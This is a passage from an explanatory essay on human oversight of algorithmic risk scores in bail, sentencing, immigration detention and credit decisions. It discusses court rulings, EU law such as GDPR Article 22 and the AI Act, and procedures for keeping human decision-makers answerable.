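Albright did not measure blame, and she claims only that her results are consistent with this explanation. In another version of her abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, she writes more cautiously that recommendations may have changed "the cost of certain decisions". In survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, following an algorithm did not protect a judge from blame. Albright's explanation could still be right, because judges act on the blame they expect, and they may expect more protection than they would get. People may also be more willing to blame a legislature than a piece of software.

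### Effort, information and obedience

The Kentucky law made release the easier decision for judges as well as the safer one. Judges had to give a reason for setting money bail for a moderate-risk defendant, but not for releasing him. The reason could be as short as "flight risk," but the judge had to have one in mind, and somebody might later question it. The judge in the example above would also release the defendant if having to give a reason raised the burden of setting bail from 6 to 11. We can't tell from Albright's data whether the law made release less dangerous for judges or made bail more troublesome.

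A judge who releases people because she can blame the legislature shifts responsibility to it. If she releases them because she can't think of a good reason for bail, the duty to explain is working as intended.

The recommendation could also have given judges information. They knew which defendants were at moderate risk, but not how often such defendants missed court or committed crimes. A judge might reasonably conclude from the law that moderate-risk defendants weren't very dangerous. This probably explains some of the change, but it is a poor explanation for the misdemeanour cases with no risk factors, where judges had little to learn.

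Judges may also have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature was entitled to decide how many people the state should jail. A judge could defer for this reason without being afraid of anyone. Albright's comparisons don't rule this out either.

Elections help to separate these explanations because they increase the risk of blame without changing the recommendation or how much work an override takes. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and how often defendants missed court or committed crimes changed little.

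This suggests that fear of blame affects how judges use recommendations, but the evidence is about detention. A judge worried about voters has a reason to detain high-risk defendants whatever the algorithm recommends. A more direct test of Albright's explanation would be whether recommendations for release have a larger effect on judges who are about to face voters.

### What judges say about risk scores

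Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, studied how judges use risk scores through interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts and 50 hours of observation in one of them. These courts treated the scores as advice. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and judges sometimes received the reports as the case began.

Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes used the risk assessment score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wants the defendant locked up, he explains in court that a risk assessment guides the judges and that his job, given the statute and the score, is to set a bond that protects the community. This may be true, but it leaves out that he could have decided otherwise, so the victim may think the score decided the matter.

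Judges in the court that Esthappan observed opened their hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When the score didn't suit them, they said they were deciding "despite" it and gave their own view of the case. Judge Garcia, for example, detained a man with a low score because his gun had a high-capacity magazine. She also described ignoring the high score of a 62-year-old who had a long criminal record and a tenth of a gram of crack.

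Both decisions may well have been right, since the score left out weapons and gave a lot of weight to old offences. But judges who cite a score when they agree with it and dismiss it when they don't can make it appear to support decisions it didn't influence. A binding rule would protect judges from blame more reliably than advice they can ignore, but it would sometimes force them to make decisions they didn't want.

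The protection is also uneven. According to Esthappan, a judge takes a political risk by releasing someone with a high score, but not by detaining someone with a low one. A low score therefore makes release safer for the judge and a high score makes it riskier, while detention is politically safe whatever the score. Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to legitimise harsh decisions, although Judge Hall's example was a lenient one.

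Interviews like these show how judges explain their decisions, but Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews don't systematically show how the scores affected who went to jail. The 27 judges were fewer than half of those handling such hearings in the four courts. Judge Hall's admission is more credible than most self-reports because it doesn't flatter him. But the interviews also support the rival explanations. Judge Brown said he relied on the score when he had no time to read the file, and Judge Williams found very high and very low scores informative.

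### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's sentencing guidelines recommend a range for each felony, and a judge who goes outside it has to write down why. In 2002, the state added a risk score for people guilty of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent convictions. It aimed to keep the lowest-risk 25 per cent out of jail or prison. If a defendant scored below the cut-off, the cover sheet of the guidelines had a tick next to "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then choose the alternative without having to justify leniency in writing, and could still impose the usual sentence without giving a reason.

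*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a working paper by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), found that defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges clearly noticed the tick recommending an alternative to incarceration, but fewer than half of the defendants with one avoided jail or prison. Harsher sentences for people with higher scores cancelled out the leniency, so the overall incarceration rate stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the tool less over time.

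Age is a large part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac simulated the effect of judges always following the recommendations and compared it with the tool's actual effect.

| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
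|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 percentage points higher | 15 percentage points higher |
| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

A researcher who counted only reoffending would record this leniency toward younger defendants as mistakes. The judges might reply that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same theft, and that the score doesn't measure what anyone deserves. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret the pattern of departures as a sign that judges had their own objectives.

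Some of those departures are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the tool, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores on average, but judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. A judge who cited the score to justify a Black defendant's longer sentence would have to explain why a white defendant with the same score was treated more leniently.

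Judges also don't always choose the sentence themselves. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defence can agree on a specific sentence for the judge to approve. The score is available while they negotiate, so a prosecutor can use it too. A judge who rejects the agreement has to hand the case to another judge.

According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms of this kind had little or no effect on incarceration rates in Virginia or Kentucky, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is compatible with Albright's results because she measured how often judges set money bail, which some defendants can pay. Esthappan also mentions earlier research in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then, as official support for the tool weakened, fell just as sharply.

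Judges in Pennsylvania hardly used a sentencing risk tool, and they couldn't hide behind recommendations they never saw. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) attributes the low use to organisational problems rather than distrust of algorithms. Counties had different habits about preparing reports before sentencing, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of opposition, and information about it didn't reach judges properly.

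### A tool for longer sentences that shortened some

Virginia's other risk tool, for sex offenders, provides better evidence that recommendations give judges cover. It raised the upper end of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, depending on the score, but never lowered the range for a low score. Stevenson and Doleac call this a "one-way ratchet" in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*. It was a soft one-way limit, because judges could give some offenders much longer sentences without a written justification, but still needed one to go below the range.

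Sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as expected, but sentences for rape fell. The state had also raised the lower end of the range for sexual assault, which made it harder for judges to be lenient, but it had not done so for rape. This explains why the two offences differed, but not why a tool that could only recommend more prison would lead to less prison time for rape.

Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender whose crimes featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Many of the judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. If a man with a low score commits another rape after a short sentence, the judge can at least show that the official assessment had put the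 man in the lowest risk group.

Effort can't explain this result as it might in Kentucky, because the tool did not make a short sentence any easier to give. New information might explain it if judges learned that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but the score only ranked offenders against each other and gave no reoffending rates. The political explanation therefore looks the most plausible of the three, although nobody has tested it directly and the number of cases was small.

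### When "I had no choice" stopped being true

The US federal sentencing guidelines offer a comparison from before the spread of risk scores. They set a range of months based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record, without predicting anything. Judges generally had to stay within the range until 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they can sentence outside it.

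A judge who said in 2004 that the guidelines left her no choice was often right, but in 2006 the same claim was wrong unless a separate law set a minimum sentence. Suppose that in 2004 she gave a drug courier 70 months and said she would have preferred 40, and in 2006 she sentences a very similar courier. If she gives him 40 months, her earlier complaint was sincere. If she gives him 70 again, the old rule was probably not her real reason, or at least not the only one. Such evidence would help distinguish Frankfurt's officers, who all cited the same threat but acted on different motives.

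The test isn't conclusive. After years of working with the same ranges, 70 months may seem normal to her. She may worry about an appeal, or the prosecutor may have chosen different charges. Albright describes a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that used people's mistakes in calculating guideline sentences. Recommendations that were accidentally too high or too low still affected the sentences judges gave. Those judges can't have been following the real rule, since the number they were given was wrong, and they presumably believed they were using their own judgement.

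The federal comparison can therefore show whether a particular judge's excuse was true and how much an official number influences someone who is free to reject it. But it can't show how judges treat a prediction, because a guideline range is openly a policy about punishment, while a risk score looks like a fact about the defendant.

### Removing the option upstream

An organisation can also change what the software can recommend without changing its staff's powers. Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk tool to decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases continued. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. It also made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

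*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and after the change. Officers could still release people, but releases fell by about half, from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention for people it would previously have recommended for release or referral. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

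Before the change, ICE officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations for release and almost none of its recommendations for detention. Hausman knows of no court in which judges accept recommendations to detain so consistently. In one bail setting he cites, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers may behave differently because, unlike independent judges, they answer to supervisors.

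ICE changed the flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman can't tell how much of the fall came from the missing recommendation. This hardly affects who was responsible, because management made both changes. An officer who detained a harmless person after June 2017 could have chosen release, but a supervisor might well have reversed it. Under the blame formula, the less likely a release was to stand, the smaller the officer's share of the blame. The people who changed the software affected every case without being named on any of the decisions.

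Hausman argues that agencies should be as open about changing a risk assessment as about any other change of policy. If ICE had issued a written order to stop releasing low-risk people, lawyers and journalists could have challenged it. A detainee who learned only that an officer had agreed with a risk assessment would have no reason to suspect that the assessment could no longer recommend release.

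### What a uniform limit would lose

So far, these cases give little reason to trust either the people who design recommendations or the people who depart from them. The strongest evidence for limiting judges' overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studies how accurate bail judges are when they override an algorithm. The paper develops methods for measuring that accuracy even though no one can observe which detentions were needless.

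They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. Other judges became harsher after someone whose case they had not handled was arrested for a violent crime while on release, as one would expect if they feared similar publicity about their own decisions.

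These figures are averages for each judge, so a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still be right in many of her overrides. But if a state had 100 bail judges who followed the same pattern and overrode equally often, a ban on overrides would stop 90 of them from making decisions worse on average and 10 from making them better. The ban would improve accuracy unless the 10 improved decisions far more per case than the 90 worsened them.

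This argument is strongest for bail, where the law requires judges mainly to predict one thing, and is harder to apply to sentencing. If Virginia judges had always followed the algorithm, they would have sent many more young people to prison, and whether that would have been an improvement depends on the purpose of punishment. Under a ban on overrides, every later change in the software would also have directly affected defendants. Even at ICE, where officers rarely overrode the tool, a few people were released because someone disagreed with it.

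The state could restrict overrides only for judges with bad records. That would keep the contribution of the best ten, but it would require years of data on each judge and threaten their independence. Two defendants with identical files would also have different rights depending on which judge heard their cases. Their chances already depend on the judge, but a state would find it awkward to write that difference into law.

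A limit on the reasons judges can give for an override would be easier to defend. Banks already distinguish overrides based on facts the model lacked from overrides based on a hunch, and the better judges seem to rely on the first kind. A state could let bail judges depart from a recommendation only if they name a relevant fact that the score doesn't include, such as a new job in another state or a sister who has promised to drive the defendant to court. Kentucky's "flight risk" reason wouldn't qualify, because the score already predicts flight and a judge who gives that reason is only saying that she disagrees with the prediction.

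## Where law and procedure place responsibility

If a state let bail judges depart from a score only for certain reasons, somebody would have to check those reasons afterwards. Courts and regulators reviewing algorithmic decisions often first ask whether a human decided at all. The answer can determine which rules apply and which organisation has to explain its actions.

### When a score counts as a decision

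European law addresses this question most directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of online credit. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

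Suppose the caterer lives in Germany and trades in her own name, so her business data are also her personal data. If the bank's software rejects her loan application without an officer's involvement, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If an officer signs the refusal, the bank can say that a human made the decision. An outside agency that supplied the credit score can say that it didn't make the decision.

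The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), decided *OQ v Land Hessen* in 2023. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions, an argument the CJEU rejected.

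Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and significantly affects a person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on what lenders did with it. The referring German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

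The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If the law had treated only the bank's refusal as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic of the score to OQ. The bank could not have explained it either, because lenders generally don't have that information.

The ruling treats only some credit scores as decisions. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, points out, the result depends on a factual finding about how closely lenders follow the score.

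### How a bank's rule changes the scorer's duties

Because of that finding of fact, a bank's override limit can change the legal position of the agency that scores its applicants. Suppose 200 applicants fall below a cut-off on the agency's score, and the bank's officers read the files and approve 60 of them. The bank has refused 70 per cent, which is hard to describe as almost all. If the bank then bans overrides, it refuses all 200. The agency's formula hasn't changed, but its score is now much more likely to count as a decision. The CJEU gave no percentage at which this happens, so an agency whose customers refuse 85 per cent of low scorers can't be sure whether its score counts as a decision.

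Once the score counts as a decision, the agency needs one of the three exceptions and must explain the score's logic to anyone who asks about their own case. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these obligations fall on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender", so the bank still has its own. As with blame, adding to one party's legal duties doesn't necessarily reduce another's.

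The test is how much lenders rely on the score, and their reasons seem to matter little. Officers may refuse nearly everyone below the cut-off because they have no "approve" button, because the override form takes an hour, or because they have stopped thinking about the decision. The blame formula treats these officers very differently, but the agency's position would be much the same in each case. The agency might object that its score is accurate and that careful officers would have refused the same people without it. To support this, it would need opinions that officers formed from the files before they saw the score.

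Under the contract and consent exceptions, the agency has to let the caterer ask for human intervention, though that may not be what she needs. The person who handles her request could correct a wrong entry but can't lend her money. The officer who has her bankruptcy notice and her school contract still can't approve her.

The SCHUFA case involved a separate scoring agency, so it doesn't directly cover the many banks that calculate their own scores. For these banks, whether a refusal is "solely" automated depends on how much part the officer plays in it. European data protection authorities had already advised, in their guidelines on Article 22, that a human check must be more than a token gesture and that the person making it needs the authority to change the decision, which an officer who can only press "decline" doesn't have.

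In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was insufficient. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must see the material and weigh the two sides' interests. The caterer could learn from such an explanation that her five months of late payments changed the result, and would then know to send the bankruptcy notice.

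### A rule under revision

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would loosen several data laws. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a rule that allows automated decisions under certain conditions. The change matters because the CJEU had stressed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A bank that unlawfully automates its refusals is therefore in breach even if no applicant complains.

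The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use. At present, the caterer's lawyer could argue that an automatic refusal wasn't "necessary" because an officer could have made the decision. Under the draft that the member states' governments discussed in May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a human's ability to make the decision would not prevent a bank from leaving it to software. However, that draft does appear to describe Article 22 as a right again. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had already welcomed signs in March that the governments were dropping the plan to restructure the article.

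If the change to the contract exception became law, a bank could remove the officer without having to show that this was necessary. The caterer would keep her right to human intervention. The change might also make the process slightly more honest, since a bank that can lawfully automate its refusals has less reason to employ someone to sign them.

None of this is in force. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explained on 24 November that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the negotiations finish.

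### The power to override under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places more weight on whether a human could have decided differently than on whether a human made the decision. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, which generally include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. The organisations that use the systems also have duties. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) notes the Act's emphasis on giving overseers the necessary skills, training and authority.

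A bank would find it hard to comply if it made the caterer's officer the overseer and then disabled the "approve" button, even if the button had worked when the software arrived. But the Act doesn't require a person to decide every case. The bank could classify its officers as clerks and assign oversight to a small team at head office that could reverse any refusal. That would be reasonable if the team read individual files, but the oversight would not be meaningful if it looked only at monthly averages.

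Soft limits are harder to judge by this standard. The Act sets no maximum length for an override form, and an officer who would lose his bonus for approving the caterer can still technically approve her. The best legal argument against such a penalty probably rests on the word "authority", because an employee whom the bank punishes for using a power has it only in a limited sense. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much punishment is too much.

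The AI Act's high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until then, European borrowers have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, explained in March that lawmakers had split the AI Act amendments from the rest of the Omnibus because they needed to postpone deadlines due in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the provisional agreement to 7 May. The EU adopted the change on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

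The Platform Work Directive covers workers on digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Aida Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, describes how it provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take "or support". Because of the words "or support", a platform can't avoid the review by having an employee approve the system's proposal. However, she warns that weaker GDPR rules on access and transparency could leave workers with less evidence when they challenge a decision.

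### A limit on following the score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin restricted how far judges may follow an algorithm, rather than how far they may override it. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, which rated him a high risk. He argued that the sentence violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't check the tool's method, which the company kept secret.

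The court upheld his sentence but set conditions on how judges may use risk scores in future cases. A judge may consider a score, for instance when deciding whether an offender can safely serve the sentence outside prison, but it can't be the determining factor. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They have to justify the sentence with reasons independent of the score, and the report containing the score has to state the tool's limitations, including doubts about how it classifies minority offenders.

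These conditions rule out a hard limit on overrides in Wisconsin sentencing, because a judge who had to follow the score would be letting it determine the sentence. They do much less to stop judges from choosing to defer to the score. The trial judge in *Loomis* later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, but, as Rubel and colleagues admit, he may have been confabulating.

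In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU considered what usually happens to people with low scores, while in *Loomis* the Wisconsin court considered the reasons for one defendant's sentence. A loan officer might refuse 199 of 200 low scorers and write a sensible, separate explanation each time. His decisions would be his own under the *Loomis* standard, but under the *SCHUFA* standard the scores would probably count as the decisions.

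The table compares these tests with the AI Act's. The last two columns are inferences from the rules, not rulings.

| Test | What the reviewer looks for | Decision-maker can only confirm | Decision-maker could override but never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | How strongly lenders rely on the score | Score is probably a decision | Score is probably a decision |
| AI Act | Whether overseers can reverse an output | Probably a breach, unless someone else can | No breach for that reason alone |
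| *Loomis* | Independent reasons in the individual case | Not allowed | Allowed if the reasons stand up |

Lazy officers fail the SCHUFA test, but so do careful officers who agree with a good score. Any officer who writes well can pass the *Loomis* test. A regulator checking whether a bank's human review is real would do well to use both tests, first checking the override rate and then reading a sample of the officers' reasons.

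### Laws that require a clinician to decide

A legislature can reserve a decision for a qualified person, as California did for health insurers in the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Under the Act, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may still use algorithms in their reviews, but the algorithms may not rely solely on data about groups of patients and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

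naviHealth's case managers learned to ask why a patient would be any different from similar ones. The rule on group data requires the insurer to look at the individual instead of waiting for a nurse to prove that the patient is an exception. The rule might not have helped those patients, though, because federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

Requiring a physician to decide also doesn't prevent an insurer from putting considerable pressure on that physician. An insurer could give its reviewers four minutes per file and a target for how closely their decisions match the algorithm's, and every refusal would still have a licensed doctor's name on it. The law would then have created a moral crumple zone, in which the doctor is blamed for decisions they had little control over.

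A legislature could address this more directly by forbidding employers to discipline a clinician for departing from a recommendation on reasonable clinical grounds. Employers could fairly object if the rule stopped them from correcting a clinician who is often wrong, so it would have to protect reasonable mistakes but not bad practice. Someone would then have to review overrides on their merits, which takes more work than counting them.

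### Procedures that keep someone answerable

The law mostly leaves the details to organisations, so a bank that wants somebody to be able to answer the caterer has to choose its own procedures. Each common procedure can fail in a predictable way.

A written reason gives her something to dispute, though in Kentucky two words were enough. A better form would require the officer to name the fact the score left out and the document that supports it. If officers must also give reasons for agreeing with the score, as at the Chinese lender, following it is no longer the easy choice, but they can still base their decision on the score and invent a reason afterward.

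*Judging before seeing the recommendation* deals with that problem. It may reduce the blame on the officer, as it did for the radiologist who read the scan first, and it produces useful records. Suppose an officer would approve 30 of 100 low-scoring applicants on first reading, but only 12 after seeing the scores. The 18 changes show how strongly the bank draws on the score, which a court applying the SCHUFA test would want to know. They don't show whether the score improved his decisions or merely frightened him. The drawback is that a proper first reading takes time, and an officer in a hurry will soon learn to enter a guess and wait for the score.

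*Instructions that stress responsibility* are easier to introduce. If telling the hotel staff that they had little freedom made them behave worse, it might help for a manager to tell staff that they have a lot. But such an instruction can become a formality. Crafa and Scantamburlo object that organisations treat oversight as just another procedure, when its purpose is to bring in judgement that a procedure can't supply.

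Crafa and Scantamburlo propose "moral exercises", loosely modelled on how early monastic communities made decisions. Participants read about an AI application, privately choose the risk that worries them most and write one recommendation. They then sit in a circle and read their notes aloud, without comment, and each picks out a recommendation by somebody else. Three pilots were run in 2024, with a company, a group of researchers and a class of students. The exercise might well make a bank's staff more alert to what its model leaves out. But discussing risks in a quiet room is very different from overriding a score on a busy afternoon, and reflection won't help an officer whose system doesn't let him override it. If the exercise makes him feel more responsible without giving him more power, it leaves him worse off.

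*Escalation* suits hard limits best, because it gives the officer something to do when he can't override. But it usually sends the case to someone who has more authority and knows less about it, so the officer has to be able to send the caterer's documents, not just her reference number. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from naviHealth, where the physician who could extend a stay may not have read what the case manager knew. It would also help to set a deadline and record the name of whoever misses it.

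*Logs* make it possible to check the other procedures. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU noted that an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with data protection principles, which is hardly possible without records. Ponce Del Castillo similarly argues that if the law relieves companies of a duty to document, the people they harm may find it harder to prove anything. Logs are little use if hardly anybody reads them, as happened with the scoring trials at the European bank. Most logs also record only what a person chose. If the caterer's file says "declined by officer 4417 at 10:42", it should also show which buttons were working and how long the officer had the file open, so that the log does not become evidence against someone who had no choice.

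*Naming the deploying organisation as the decider* takes almost no effort. A letter that begins "We refused your application because we do not lend below this score" shows the caterer that the bank made the rule, which avoids agency laundering. But "we" doesn't identify anyone the caterer can contact. Unless the letter also names a person or an office with the power to change the result, the caterer can't act on the bank's acceptance of responsibility.

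A bank with a hard limit needs escalation and a candid letter most, because its officers' reasons and first impressions can't change the decision. Under a soft limit, finding out what officers thought before they saw the score is more important, because only that can show whether the limit is blocking bad hunches or good information.

### What people do with the power to adjust

Most of these laws and procedures assume that a person who can change a recommendation will improve it. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested this in an online experiment with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich. The students read short profiles of people and predicted how well each had done in a mathematics test. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model or from another person to help them. The two estimates for each profile were almost identical by design,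 but the students knew only that the two sources were equally accurate on average, with a typical error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

Some students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, which amounts to a hard limit, while others could adjust it. Those who had to accept it chose the model over the person 66 per cent of the time. Being able to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points and made students more confident in their predictions, but the adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

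Most worryingly, students were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large, and when they did adjust one, they tended to make smaller changes, as Sele and Chugunova explain in their summary. Supporters of human oversight hope for the reverse. Suppose four recommendations are wrong by 5, 10, 15 and 50 points, or 80 in total. A checker who improves each of the first three by 3 points removes 9 points of error, while one who ignores those and halves the last error removes 25.

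This is probably because people have trouble recognizing a large error when they have nothing to compare it with. The students had only a short profile and no private knowledge of the people in it, so their changes resembled a bank's overrides based on intuition. The caterer's officer has a document that contradicts the score, which is a much better reason to intervene. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the overseer's expertise and information. The loss of accuracy was also not statistically significant among students who had taken the model's advice.

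The experiment is weak evidence against letting informed professionals override an algorithm, and stronger evidence against giving every user a right to adjust its output. The increase in use may matter more for responsibility. If people are more willing to use an algorithm because they can change its output, a law that guarantees human oversight could spread algorithms to decisions where people would otherwise have hesitated to use them. That would be fine if the oversight worked, but the students' added confidence came with worse predictions.

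### Nominal oversight or open automation?

Some critics go further and think that a human who only appears to decide is worse than no human at all. They have a good legal argument. If a German bank openly automates its decision to refuse the caterer, she has a right to an explanation of the logic and, in most such cases, to human intervention. If an officer signs the refusal after a glance, the bank can claim that Article 22 doesn't apply. She may then lose those rights even though the officer added no thought to the decision, because she has to prove that his part was a formality, which will be difficult when she can't see his screen.

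It may also turn the officer into a moral crumple zone and reassure the public that somebody is watching. Green concluded from his survey that governments should stop using human oversight to justify flawed algorithms. He would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its proposed oversight, and to submit both claims to public review. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, and an overseer who can't catch mistakes wouldn't count in its favour.

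One argument for keeping a human check is that some people catch mistakes. Staff in Allegheny County corrected many of the screening tool's errors, evaluators at a lender reduced wrongful rejections, and about one bail judge in ten did better than the algorithm by overriding it. A person can also notice that something is wrong with the system itself, such as when every baker in town fails in the same month. A weak check can also be strengthened, and it is easier to give an existing reviewer more time and a working override button than to persuade a bank to rehire reviewers once it is used to operating without them.

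That last consideration has some practical force, but it can excuse a sham check for years. The other examples are about people who had real power and, in the best cases, information that the algorithm lacked, so they support only real checks. The caterer is better off with an openly automatic decision that she has a right to contest than with an officer who can only confirm refusals. But where the law gives her no right to contest an automatic decision, a reluctant officer who can tell her which document to send may be the only help she gets.

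A bank can have officers review only the refusals that applicants contest, instead of having them sign every file or involving no people at all. If it refuses 1,000 applicants and an officer spends four minutes on each, the checks take about 67 hours. If 50 of those applicants contest the decision, the same hours would allow an 80-minute review of each case by someone with the authority to reverse the refusal. That is a far better use of the officer's time for an applicant who has a good explanation and the energy to complain.

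Many people with a good case never contest a refusal. They may be too busy, assume that the computer must be right, or not know that they can. So the bank should spend some of the 67 hours reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals. If it reviewed 40 contested files and 10 uncontested ones, the 10 would be too few to help many people, but over a year of such samples the bank would learn roughly how often it wrongly refuses applicants who don't contest the decision.
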